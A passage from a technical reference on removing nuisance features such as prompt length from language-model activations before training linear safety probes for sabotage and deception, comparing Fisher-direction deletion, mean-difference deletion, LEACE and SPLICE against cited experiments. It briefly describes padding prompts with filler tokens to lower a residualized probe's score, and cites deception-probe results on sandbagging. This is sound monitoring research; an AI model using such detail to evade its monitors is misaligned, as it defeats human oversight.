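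Either approach then needs data from elsewhere. Deletion can take the length direction from separate ordinary prompts, which assumes that length affects sabotage transcripts in the same way. Correcting the data requires someone to write short examples of sabotage and long ordinary prompts, which assumes that these resemble real ones. The second assumption is somewhat easier to check, because people can read the new examples.

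## Which direction has to be deleted

A developer who decides to remove length should delete the mean difference δ, not Fisher's direction Σ⁻¹δ. Fisher's direction is the best one for reading length from an activation, but a change in length moves activations along δ, so a probe stops responding to length only if its weights are perpendicular to δ.

### Reading a nuisance and removing it

Let w be the weights of the finished probe, applied to the original activations. Making a short prompt long changes its activation by δ on average, which changes the score by wᵀδ, so the probe is insensitive to length when wᵀδ = 0. Deleting a direction v before training guarantees only that wᵀv = 0. If v points along δ, this makes the probe insensitive to length. If v is Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹δ, the deletion gives wᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 0 instead. This guarantees wᵀδ = 0 only when Σ⁻¹δ and δ lie along the same line,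 which happens when δ is an eigenvector of Σ.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates with variances 4 and 1 within each length class, and long prompts average 2 higher on the first coordinate and 1 higher on the second. Then the within-class covariance is Σ = diag(4, 1), the difference in means is δ = (2, 1), and Fisher's direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (0.5, 1). Mean scores along this direction differ by 2 between the classes, and the variance within each class is 2. For Gaussian scores with equal variances and means d standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), which here is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, the highest that any linear classifier of length can reach.

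Deleting Fisher's direction leaves only (2, −1) for a newly trained reader to use. Long prompts score 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 higher on average along this direction, with a standard deviation of √17, so AUROC is still 0.70. Deleting δ instead leaves (1, −2), along which long and short prompts have the same average score, so AUROC is 0.50.

Deleting Fisher's direction removes less as the variances become more unequal. With variances of 100 and 1 and δ = (10, 1), the best reader again starts at 0.84, but deleting its direction only lowers a refitted reader to 0.76. In real activations, the mean difference and Fisher's direction can be nearly perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.022 in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes for conflicting instructions, which measured a target rather than a nuisance. The geometry is the same for a nuisance, so deleting a Fisher direction at that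 angle would leave 99.98 percent of the mean difference's length.

This kind of mismatch is also possible in theory. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction a model uses to represent a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it. The two are guaranteed to be closely aligned only if both vectors have a length near 1.

Developers add a ridge term to make Σ invertible, but it also makes the deletion work better. The larger the ridge, the further the estimate moves from Fisher's direction towards δ, and the more the deletion improves. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, deleting the direction estimated with a ridge of 9 lowers the refitted reader to 0.55, compared with 0.70 without the ridge.

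The reason is clearer if we write wᵀδ as wᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹δ), which is the covariance, within a length class, between the probe's scores and those of the best length reader. If the probe is insensitive to length, this covariance is zero, so the two sets of scores are uncorrelated within the class. Perpendicular weights don't ensure this, because two weighted sums with perpendicular weights can still be correlated when the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances.

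Repeating the deletion, as iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does, is an inefficient fix. If each round deletes the exact Fisher direction of what remains, k rounds delete the span of Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ. The two averages become equal only once that span contains δ. If the eigenvalues of Σ are all different and δ has a component along every eigenvector, that takes as many rounds as there are coordinates, which leaves nothing for the safety probe. In the two-coordinate example, the second round deletes (2, −1), the last direction left. The accuracy of a length classifier would usually fall close to chance much earlier, but deleting δ achieves the same result in one step.

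### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that a labelled property is undetectable by linear classifiers if and only if every class has the same average activation. Undetectable means that no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. Equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the labels. The result holds even if the activations are skewed or multimodal, or the classes have different covariances.

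One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss within a class is at least the loss it would have if every activation in that class were replaced by the class average. If all classes have the same average, the classifier would make the same prediction for every class after this replacement, so its original loss can't be lower than that of the best constant prediction.

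For the other half, suppose there are two classes and a share p of the prompts is long, and start from the best constant prediction. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. If δ isn't zero, moving the weights slightly along δ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant.

The theorem covers losses such as cross-entropy, but it doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC for every distribution. Suppose every short prompt has the value 0 on some coordinate, while long prompts have the value −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing about length from this coordinate. But a rule that labels prompts with values below −0.5 as long is right for all short prompts and two thirds of long ones. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, equal averages make their distributions identical,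 so no rule does better than chance. If the covariances differ, a nonlinear classifier can still do better than chance even when the averages are equal.

The theorem also means that a developer has to delete at most one fewer direction than there are classes. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, by deleting 17 dimensions. They also ran 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. In another test, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies by deleting one dimension, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance.

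### The formula for two classes

Of the many projections that can equalize the class averages, LEACE changes activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It whitens the activations with their total covariance Σ_T, removes the component along the whitened mean difference, and then reverses the whitening.

With two classes, the whitened mean difference is a = Σ_T^(−1/2)δ. The component of a whitened activation along it is [aᵀΣ_T^(−1/2)(x − μ) / aᵀa] a, where μ is the overall average. Reversing the whitening multiplies a by Σ_T^(1/2), which gives back δ. LEACE therefore replaces x by

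x − [δᵀΣ_T⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ_T⁻¹δ)] δ

The total covariance is Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, Σ_T⁻¹δ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. The multiple cancels in the fraction, leaving

x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

LEACE measures the nuisance with Fisher's direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. The practice described at the start of this reference uses Fisher's direction for both steps, which is a mistake in the subtraction step.

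The table compares the methods on the example, with half the prompts long and the overall average held fixed.

| Operation | Subtracts along | Long average minus short average | AUROC for length after refitting | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (2, 1) | 0.84 | 0 |
| Delete Fisher's direction | (0.5, 1) | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| Delete the mean difference | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4.65 |
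| LEACE | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 3.75 |

Deleting Fisher's direction changes the activations least, but it leaves the gap between the averages at 60 percent of its original length. LEACE also moves the activations onto the line perpendicular to (0.5, 1), but it moves them parallel to δ, so the long and short averages end up at the same point.

Belrose and colleagues give an even simpler example of how LEACE preserves information. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 at random, the label is independently 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Orthogonal deletion sets the second coordinate to 0. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which is the best reconstruction without the label. This reduces the mean squared change from 2 to 1.

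Whitening the data first makes the Fisher recipe sound. In whitened coordinates Σ is the identity matrix, so the mean difference and Fisher's direction coincide. Deleting that direction and converting back is the same operation as LEACE. In the example, whitening halves the first coordinate, so δ becomes (1, 1) and deletion leaves the direction (1, −1). In the original coordinates, a probe along that direction becomes a probe along (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the original δ, as required.

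A developer with a poor estimate of Σ can still equalize the averages this way. The update subtracts exactly δ from the gap between the class averages even if any other positive-definite matrix M replaces Σ⁻¹ in the formula. An inaccurate M changes the activations more than necessary but doesn't undo the erasure. But with Fisher deletion, an error in Σ⁻¹ changes which direction the developer deletes.

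The order of operations also matters for ordinary scaling. If a developer divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and computes a mean difference from the scaled activations, the entries of that difference are in scaled units. To delete the direction from the unscaled activations, the developer must first multiply each entry by the corresponding standard deviation. The weights of a probe trained on the scaled activations must instead be divided by the standard deviations, and using the wrong conversion deletes the wrong direction.

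### When LEACE and plain deletion give the same probe

LEACE and orthogonal deletion of δ change activations differently, but they allow exactly the same probes. Either operation can be written as a matrix P. A probe trained on Px with weights θ has the score θᵀPx, so its weights on the original activations are w = Pᵀθ. As θ varies, w ranges over all vectors perpendicular to every vector that P maps to zero. Both operations map only multiples of δ to zero, so both allow exactly those w with wᵀδ = 0. Training without a penalty therefore minimizes the same loss over the same set of probes. Deleting Fisher's direction allows a different set, the vectors perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ.

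*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that probes trained after any two projections that remove the same directions make identical predictions on every activation, provided the loss has a unique minimum. The paper's method, SPLICE, also removes δ but exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and the target label. Under these conditions, it has no advantage over plain deletion.

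A penalty on the probe's squared length breaks the equivalence between orthogonal deletion and LEACE because it applies to θ, not to Pᵀθ. In the example, the probe w = (1, −2) has a squared length of 5 after orthogonal deletion. After LEACE, θ = (1.6, −0.8) produces the same scores with a squared length of 3.2, so the same penalty strength shrinks the probe less.

The requirement of a unique minimum is a serious restriction for safety probes. Logistic regression without a penalty has no minimum when a linear rule can classify every training example correctly. Training then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on the coordinates, so the choice between LEACE and plain deletion can affect the probe even without a penalty. Both methods still make the probe insensitive to the measured shift, because every allowed probe satisfies wᵀδ = 0.

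The difference is much larger if the model or probe that uses the edited activations is not refitted. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B and left the model's weights unchanged. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with orthogonal deletion. Developers who edit a running model therefore have a strong reason to prefer LEACE, while those who only train a probe on stored activations can start with plain deletion of δ.

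### Measuring the mean difference on biased data

The average long prompt minus the average short prompt can include the effect of harmfulness as well as the effect of length. In the earlier dataset, where 90 percent of harmful prompts are long and 90 percent of harmless ones are short, long prompts are 80 percentage points more likely to be harmful than short ones. If the effects of length and harmfulness add, the measured difference is δ + 0.8τ. Deleting it forces wᵀδ = −0.8wᵀτ, so the finished probe has a nuisance sensitivity of −0.8 and treats length as evidence that a prompt is harmless.

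LEACE has the same problem if the developer gives it only length labels. It makes every linear score have the same average for long and short prompts, even though the long prompts in this dataset are more harmful. The developer should measure δ either among prompts with the same target label or on separate prompts that are all harmless. Klein took the first approach, deleting the mean differences within each target class.

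### Length as a number

Dividing prompts into long and short discards information in the token count. Belrose and colleagues extend LEACE to continuous labels, but only for squared error. Under that loss, the best linear regression predicts length no better than a constant if and only if every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with length. The direction to delete is the vector of the coordinates' covariances with length. This vector is proportional to b, the vector of slopes from regressing each coordinate on length, so b replaces δ in the formula.

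Zero covariance with length does not guarantee equal averages at every length. If a coordinate is high for very short and very long prompts and low for medium ones, its covariance with length can be zero, and a linear classifier could still separate medium prompts from the rest. Using several length bins, or deleting the slopes for both length and its square, would address this. Token counts and their logarithms also give different slopes, so the developer has to choose a scale on which the relationship is roughly linear.

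Residualization subtracts b(n − n̄), where n is the prompt's length and n̄ is the average length. LEACE can't look up n, so it uses n̂, the best linear estimate of length from the activation itself. Rearranging its formula shows that it subtracts

b(n̂ − n̄) / R²

where R² is the share of the variance in length that n̂ explains. If the activations encode length perfectly along a line, R² is 1 and the two methods are identical. Otherwise LEACE makes a larger change than residualization, by a factor of 1/R² in mean squared distance. Belrose and colleagues call the residual version Oracle LEACE and prove that no smaller edit removes the covariance when the label is available.

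Residualization requires the length of every new prompt, but it lets the probe keep the part of the target's signal that lies along b. In the earlier example with τ = (1, 0), δ = (1, 1) and noise of variance 1, deleting δ limited the probe to an AUROC of 0.69. Subtracting the effect of the known length restores 0.76, the value when length doesn't vary. Residualization is therefore probably the better choice for length if the slopes are accurate.

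An attacker might be able to exploit residualization, however, because it subtracts (wᵀb)n from the score. If wᵀb is positive, filler tokens that raise n without moving the activation in the usual way lower the score. This attack wouldn't work against deletion, which doesn't use the token count. Deletion or LEACE is also usually more practical for nuisances such as tone or format, because residualization would need a label for each new prompt.

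### What refitted probes recover

Several experiments show that when a deletion makes an old classifier fail, a newly trained one can still succeed. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Jiang then trained a probe for the answer at each position, deleted the probe's direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one case and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. After one deletion, 58 of 60 runs were within 0.02 of their original accuracy.

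Jiang explains this with an example in which a property y is stored twice, as the activation (y, y). If a probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting its weight vector's direction leaves a perfect copy of y in the second. The mean difference points along (1, 1), so deleting that direction removes both copies.

INLP needed between 66 and 100 directions, on average, to erase the bit-string property from activations with 128 coordinates, and several models reached the limit of 100 before a new probe fell to chance. The property has only two values, so by the LEACE theorem, deleting one direction would have been enough on the data used to estimate that direction. The large number of directions is evidence that INLP is inefficient, not that the property occupies many dimensions.

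Deleting mean differences can also fail if they were estimated on different data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated language directions from mathematics problems translated into eleven languages, then deleted ten such directions from activations on a second set of problems. Ten directions are enough to contain every difference between eleven averages. In three of four models, the deletion reduced the accuracy of a previously trained classifier of the prompt's language from almost perfect to between 24 and 36 percent. A classifier trained after the deletion was more than 99.7 percent accurate in all four models.

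This is consistent with the theorem, because the averages on the second set need not match those on the first. If two averages still differ by only 0.05 along a direction whose standard deviation is 0.01, a linear classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly. The most attractive use of deletion is to estimate the length direction from ordinary prompts and delete it from sabotage transcripts. Developers who do this should train a new length classifier on the transcripts after the deletion, rather than only check that the old one fails.

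Partially deleting a component leaves the nuisance readable. Punglia and colleagues note that subtracting only a fraction of a component is reversible, so in principle a retrained classifier loses no information. Partial deletion can still affect a safety probe through the probe's regularization penalty.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studies harmful requests, which is closer to the setting of safety probes. It misleadingly labels the plain mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts "LDA", so its experiments test the effect of deleting a mean difference, not a Fisher direction.

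The test deleted this direction from the activations of four small instruction-tuned models, then searched for a new direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts. The deleted direction was for the target property rather than a nuisance, but the geometry is the same.

| Activation | AUROC before deletion | AUROC after deletion and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over the prompt's tokens | 0.987 | 0.598 |
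| Last token, with chat template | 0.993 | 0.780 |

These drops are far larger than those Jiang found for probe directions, as we would expect from the theorem. AUROC stayed above 0.5, for at least two possible reasons. The study estimated the averages from 100 prompts per class and tested on other prompts, including some from different datasets. It also fitted the new direction by maximizing a smooth version of AUROC, which isn't a convex loss and can separate the classes by differences in the shape of their distributions even when the averages are equal. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives 0.813 in one appendix and 0.601 in another for what appears to be the same test on Llama's last-token activations.

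Llorente-Saguer also deleted the last-token direction from max-pooled activations at the same layer. AUROC changed by no more than 0.02, because the two pooling methods' directions were about 73 degrees apart. A length direction may well change with pooling too, so a developer should estimate it with the same layer, prompt template and pooling method as the probe.

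## What deletion does to a probe's reliance on the nuisance and to its accuracy

In the most direct test of deletion so far, Klein's probes became much less sensitive to the nuisance and lost almost no accuracy, but most still responded to it. Klein deleted mean differences measured within each target class, not Fisher directions, and didn't test prompt length. The experiment is good evidence about deletion in general, but it doesn't show whether deleting Fisher's direction for prompt length works.

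### Klein's experiment

Klein studied four target-nuisance pairs: sentiment about service and sentiment about food in restaurant reviews; occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies; and sentiment in Amazon reviews, paired with either negation words or first-person wording. An appendix adds a fifth pair, toxicity and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people in online comments.

For each combination, Klein drew training sets of 2,000 texts in which the nuisance matched the target in 50, 70 or 90 percent of them. The probes were trained on activations from seven depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over tokens. To delete the nuisance, Klein computed its mean difference separately within each target class, projected out the two resulting directions, and fitted a logistic regression.

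Klein measured nuisance sensitivity by editing test texts so that only the nuisance changed, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models checked each edit, and Klein kept only the pairs of original and edited texts that both models accepted. That left 1,451 pairs for gender but only 86 for food, so the restaurant figures are the least precise of the main results.

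The table compares logistic regression with and without deletion. Klein chose the layer and penalty for each version by AUROC on development data.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Sensitivity at 90% match | After deletion | AUROC lost | Sensitivity at 50% match | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
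| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.001 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
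| Toxicity, group mentioned | Qwen | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Toxicity, group mentioned | Gemma | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.039 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

In the four main settings, deletion removed more than half of the sensitivity at a 90 percent match. For occupation and both kinds of Amazon review, the two probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC, meaning the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lay within 0.01 of zero. Klein couldn't establish equivalence for the restaurant reviews, where the interval for Qwen includes losses of up to 0.023.

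Toxicity is the exception, because deletion reduces the probe's sensitivity to the nuisance less and lowers its AUROC much more. The judges accepted only 13 percent of the edits in one direction and 29 percent in the other. They often rejected an edit because changing the group also changed what the comment claimed about it. The sensitivities for toxicity are therefore doubtful, but the loss of AUROC doesn't depend on the edits.

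A developer should want some loss, though. Klein measured AUROC on test data with the same 90 percent match as the training data, where the nuisance helps to predict the label, so a probe that stops using the nuisance loses that help. Klein also measured AUROC on just the texts where the nuisance and the target disagree. When Klein chose the probe with the highest score on such texts in the development data, it was one trained after deletion in every training sample. On test data, the chosen probes' average sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.11, except for Qwen on restaurant reviews, where it was 0.34.

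Some sensitivity remains even though the probe's weights are perpendicular to both deleted directions, so the edits must also move activations along other directions. One likely reason is sampling error. With 2,000 texts and a 90 percent match, each of the two rare combinations has only about 100 examples for estimating an average with thousands of coordinates. Another is that an edit may not have the same effect as the natural difference between texts. For example, people who liked the food may also write longer or warmer reviews, and rewriting one sentence about food doesn't reproduce that.

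At a 50 percent match, most probes had almost no sensitivity even without deletion. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, sensitivity was 0.13, compared with 0.34 after deletion at a 90 percent match. But the balanced training sets also contained about 500 examples of each rare combination instead of 100, so balance alone may not explain the difference. Klein did not compare deletion with reweighting the same biased sample, though many developers have to choose between the two.

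Deletion also helped on balanced data in the one case where much sensitivity remained, lowering it from 0.13 to 0.02. Deletion can remove the overlap between the directions for food and service sentiment, which remains after balancing.

### How a correlation contaminates the deleted direction

Klein's choice to measure the nuisance within each target class matters a great deal. As explained above, a length direction measured without this precaution also contains harmfulness if long prompts are more often harmful. An example shows what happens when the developer deletes such a contaminated direction. Suppose that

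x = Tτ + Nδ + noise

where T and N are 1 or −1, τ = (1, 0), δ = (1, 1), and the noise has variance 1 in both coordinates and no correlation. T and N match in 90 percent of cases, so the average of N is 0.8 when T is 1 and −0.8 when T is −1. Here τ and δ are half of the full shifts, which doesn't affect their ratio.

Without deletion, the averages of the two target classes differ by 2(τ + 0.8δ), which points along (1.8, 0.8). Within each target class, N has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so Σ = I + 0.36δδᵀ. Fisher's direction for the target is proportional to (2.16, 0.44). Its nuisance sensitivity is (2.16 + 0.44)/2.16, or 1.20, so the probe responds more to the nuisance than to the target.

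By the same reasoning, the pooled mean difference between the nuisance classes lies along δ + 0.8τ = (1.8, 1). The covariance within a nuisance class is I + 0.36ττᵀ, with variances 1.36 and 1, so the pooled Fisher direction is (1.32, 1). Within each target class, T is constant, so the mean difference lies along δ. In two dimensions, each deletion leaves only one probe. The table gives each probe's AUROC on data where T and N match in 90, 50 or 10 percent of cases.

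| Deleted direction | Probe | Nuisance sensitivity | AUROC at 90% match | AUROC at 50% | AUROC at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.16, 0.44) | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Pooled mean difference | (1, −1.8) | −0.80 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Pooled Fisher direction | (1, −1.32) | −0.32 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mean difference within target classes | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Deleting the correct direction lowers AUROC by 0.14 as long as the correlation holds and raises it by 0.35 if the correlation reverses. At a 50 percent match, deleting the pooled mean difference is worse than deleting nothing, and at 90 percent it leaves the probe barely better than guessing.

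The pooled Fisher direction does less harm here than the pooled mean difference, although with a clean estimate the mean difference is the right one to delete. The target varies within each nuisance class, which raises the variance along τ, and Σ⁻¹ therefore shrinks the contamination. For noise of variance 1 and a correlation c between T and N, the pooled Fisher direction is δ + kτ, with

k = [c − (1 − c²)τᵀδ] / [1 + (1 − c²)‖τ‖²]

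and the probe's sensitivity is −k. It would be a mistake to rely on this. If τ and δ were perpendicular unit vectors, the sensitivity would be −0.59, and if τ in the example were three times as long, it would be 0.07.

The last column of the table also shows the risk of choosing probes by their AUROC on examples where target and nuisance disagree. Both contaminated deletions score 0.86 on those examples, slightly more than the correct deletion. A score that reversed the nuisance would rank them perfectly, which is why Klein calls this measure a stress test. Editing the nuisance reveals overcorrection, because padding a prompt would lower an overcorrected probe's score.

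### Experiments with a classifier's weights

An earlier critique of deletion centers on this kind of contamination. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that methods such as INLP assume a classifier for the nuisance uses only the nuisance. They prove that this assumption can fail even when the nuisance has its own coordinates and those coordinates alone classify every example correctly.

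The proof concerns the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. If features of the target also separate those few examples by nuisance label, giving these features a little weight widens the margin. The classifier's direction therefore tilts towards the target, and projecting that direction out mixes target and nuisance in the remaining activations, which later projections can't undo.

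In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues used sentence length as the nuisance and the presence of a number word as the target. They lengthened the sentences that contained number words by adding "pad" ten times. They started with a classifier that didn't use length, so a good removal method should have left it unchanged. They then applied INLP, using data in which length and target matched to varying degrees.

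At an 80 percent match, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the padding shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Stopping when accuracy first drops, a common rule for INLP, would therefore have left a classifier that relied on length more than it did before deletion. With enough projections, accuracy fell to 50 percent at every level of correlation, including none.

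On MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except a 50 percent match. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier fixed in these tests, which is harsher than what a safety probe would face. But when they retrained it after each projection, accuracy fell similarly, and stopping early again increased reliance on the nuisance.

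These results are evidence against deleting a length classifier's direction, such as Fisher's, but they are much weaker evidence against Klein's method. Kumar and colleagues deleted many directions in succession, although, by the LEACE theorem, one is enough for a two-valued nuisance, and they estimated those directions without holding the target fixed. Klein avoided both problems, and sensitivity fell in every setting with a 90 percent match.

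Developers should use the paper's proposed check, which takes little effort. It involves training a probe on prompts of a single length, applying the deletion to its input, and seeing whether the probe starts responding to padding. In the two-coordinate example, the probe (1, −1) does not respond to the nuisance. Deleting the pooled mean difference turns it into a probe along (1, −1.8), with a sensitivity of −0.80 to the nuisance, so the check would detect the mistake.

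### The cost when target and nuisance overlap

Even a perfectly measured δ may contain some of the target's signal. If the cosine between τ and δ is c, orthogonal deletion leaves √(1 − c²) of the length of τ. Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between service and food sentiment, which would leave 76 to 56 percent.

Klein's best probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.924 on balanced restaurant reviews. If noise were the same in every direction, shrinking the gap between the class averages to 76 or 56 percent of its original size would lower the AUROC to about 0.86 or 0.79. Deletion actually raised the AUROC on balanced reviews by 0.003.

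The discrepancy isn't surprising, because noise in real activations is far from uniform and a refitted probe can exploit that. The best ratio J of between-class to within-class variance was τᵀΣ⁻¹τ before deletion. Among probes with wᵀδ = 0, the best is

J = (1 − r²) τᵀΣ⁻¹τ, where r = τᵀΣ⁻¹δ / √(τᵀΣ⁻¹τ · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here r is the cosine between τ and δ after whitening, which may be very different from their cosine in the original activations. For τ = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 1) again, the original cosine is 0.71. If the noise has variance 1 in both coordinates and no correlation, r² is 0.5 and deletion halves J. But if the variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, Fisher's direction for the target is (1, −1), which is already orthogonal to δ, so r is 0 and deletion leaves J unchanged.

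A large overlap between mean differences isn't by itself a good reason to avoid deletion, but it can still make deletion reduce a probe's accuracy when the signal is weak. In Klein's synthetic data, increasing the overlap lowered the AUROC of probes trained after deletion by up to 0.09, compared with at most 0.03 for standard probes.

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, found an even more awkward overlap in factory inspection, where they wanted to detect defects in images despite changes in lighting or background. They altered the lighting and backgrounds of normal images, recorded how an image model's features moved, and kept 32 of 768 directions as the nuisance subspace. Their detector scores an image by its residuals, the differences between its features and a reconstruction by a network trained only on normal images.

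On image transformers, the nuisance subspace contained 37 to 48 percent of the squared length of defect residuals, and about as much for normal ones. A random subspace of the same size would contain about 4 percent. For the direction separating defects from normal patches, the share was even higher, at 58 percent on AeBAD-S, a set of turbine-blade images with real changes in lighting, background and viewpoint. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.76, within the range Klein found.

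Deleting the whole subspace raised image-level AUROC on AeBAD-S from 86.7 to 91.0 percent. Deletion shrank both defect and normal residuals, but changed the ratio between them by less than 5 percent. It removed more from normal images with changed lighting or backgrounds than from unchanged ones. The gain was only 0.7 points on each of two standard benchmarks without such changes.

A safety probe may not tolerate deletion as well as the inspection system did. The inspection system measures the size of a residual, which can still work after deletion when both classes shrink together, but a linear probe needs a direction that separates the classes. Even in the inspection task, deleting all the nuisance directions was not the best way to locate defects within an image. Cao and colleagues raised pixel-level AUROC from 94.4 to 94.9 percent by keeping the directions that varied most from place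 to place and weakening the deletion when the residual was already concentrated in one area.

In Kirti and Zylberberg's blood-cell experiment, deletion worked well because training had already reduced the overlap between image distortions and the signal. The distortions occupied more directions after this training. Capturing 90 percent of their variance took 33 directions in the specially trained networks and 11 in the ordinary ones. A nuisance that occupies many directions can therefore be safer to delete than one that occupies few, provided it overlaps less with the signal.

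Park and colleagues still provide the best evidence on how much deleting Fisher directions harms performance on other tasks. Besides CLIP, they tested MERU, an image-text model that places its embeddings on a curved surface. IsoAct lowered a linear probe's performance at predicting age, gender or race 89 to 98 percent of the way to its performance with shuffled labels. Image retrieval kept 94.5 to 96.9 percent of its original performance. That is a modest loss for removing so much information, but retrieval is a broad measure, and detection of a rare property such as deception could suffer more.

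### Preserving the target's covariance

Deleting the nuisance direction can also remove part of the target. SPLICE, also called SPLINCE, aims to prevent this by deleting the nuisance direction while preserving the activations' covariance with the target. This is possible only if the activations' covariances with the target and with the nuisance don't lie along the same line.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested SPLICE by predicting whether a biography described a professor, with gender as the nuisance, and whether a comment was toxic, with its language as the nuisance. They strengthened the correlation between target and nuisance in the training data and tested on data without it. After each projection, they fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. As the correlation grew, SPLICE came to outperform both LEACE and orthogonal deletion in average accuracy and in accuracy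 on the worst combination of target and nuisance.

The penalty allows these methods to differ. SPLICE keeps the target's covariance at full size, so the probe can separate the classes with smaller weights.

SPLICE doesn't correct contamination, however, because it takes both covariances from the training data as they are. In the two-coordinate example, it removes δ + 0.8τ and preserves τ + 0.8δ. Any probe trained afterwards must still be perpendicular to δ + 0.8τ, so its nuisance sensitivity is still −0.80. A developer who uses SPLICE on correlated data should first balance the examples or measure the nuisance within each target class.

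Its advantage is clearest in models that are not refitted. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters edited the last layer of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as a waitress being a woman. They measured how much a one-unit increase in a factual gender score multiplied the odds of the model writing "he" rather than "she".

| Model | Original | Orthogonal deletion | LEACE | SPLICE |
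|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods reduced the corresponding figure for stereotypes from between 3.59 and 3.98 to below 0.9, where 1 means no effect. Orthogonal deletion destroyed much of the factual signal. SPLICE kept more of it, but made the output of the Llama 2 models depend on the factual score more than it originally had, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. SPLICE also sometimes failed in middle layers, where developers often place safety probes.

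### Tests under distribution shift

No published experiment appears to delete Fisher's direction for prompt length, train a safety probe on the result, and test that probe on prompts where length relates to the target differently than in training. Klein used a similar method on other nuisances, and Park and colleagues used Fisher directions on images and molecules. The code-correctness study addressed prompt length, but it residualized length and tested on tasks from the same benchmark.

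A developer could easily adapt Klein's design to length by making 90 percent of the deceptive transcripts long and 90 percent of the honest ones short. They could then train probes after deleting the pooled Fisher direction, after deleting the mean difference within target classes, and with no deletion. Testing the probes on balanced data, reversed data, and padded transcripts would show whether deletion helps and which direction to delete.

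Yoo and Skapars (2026) did the closest work on a safety probe under distribution shift, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In one, the model reports on its insider trade. In another, it answers a question about the trade. The third concerns sandbagging. They ran PCA on the training activations and looked for a small set of components to keep, rather than deleting a named nuisance.

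| Probe trained on role-playing | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

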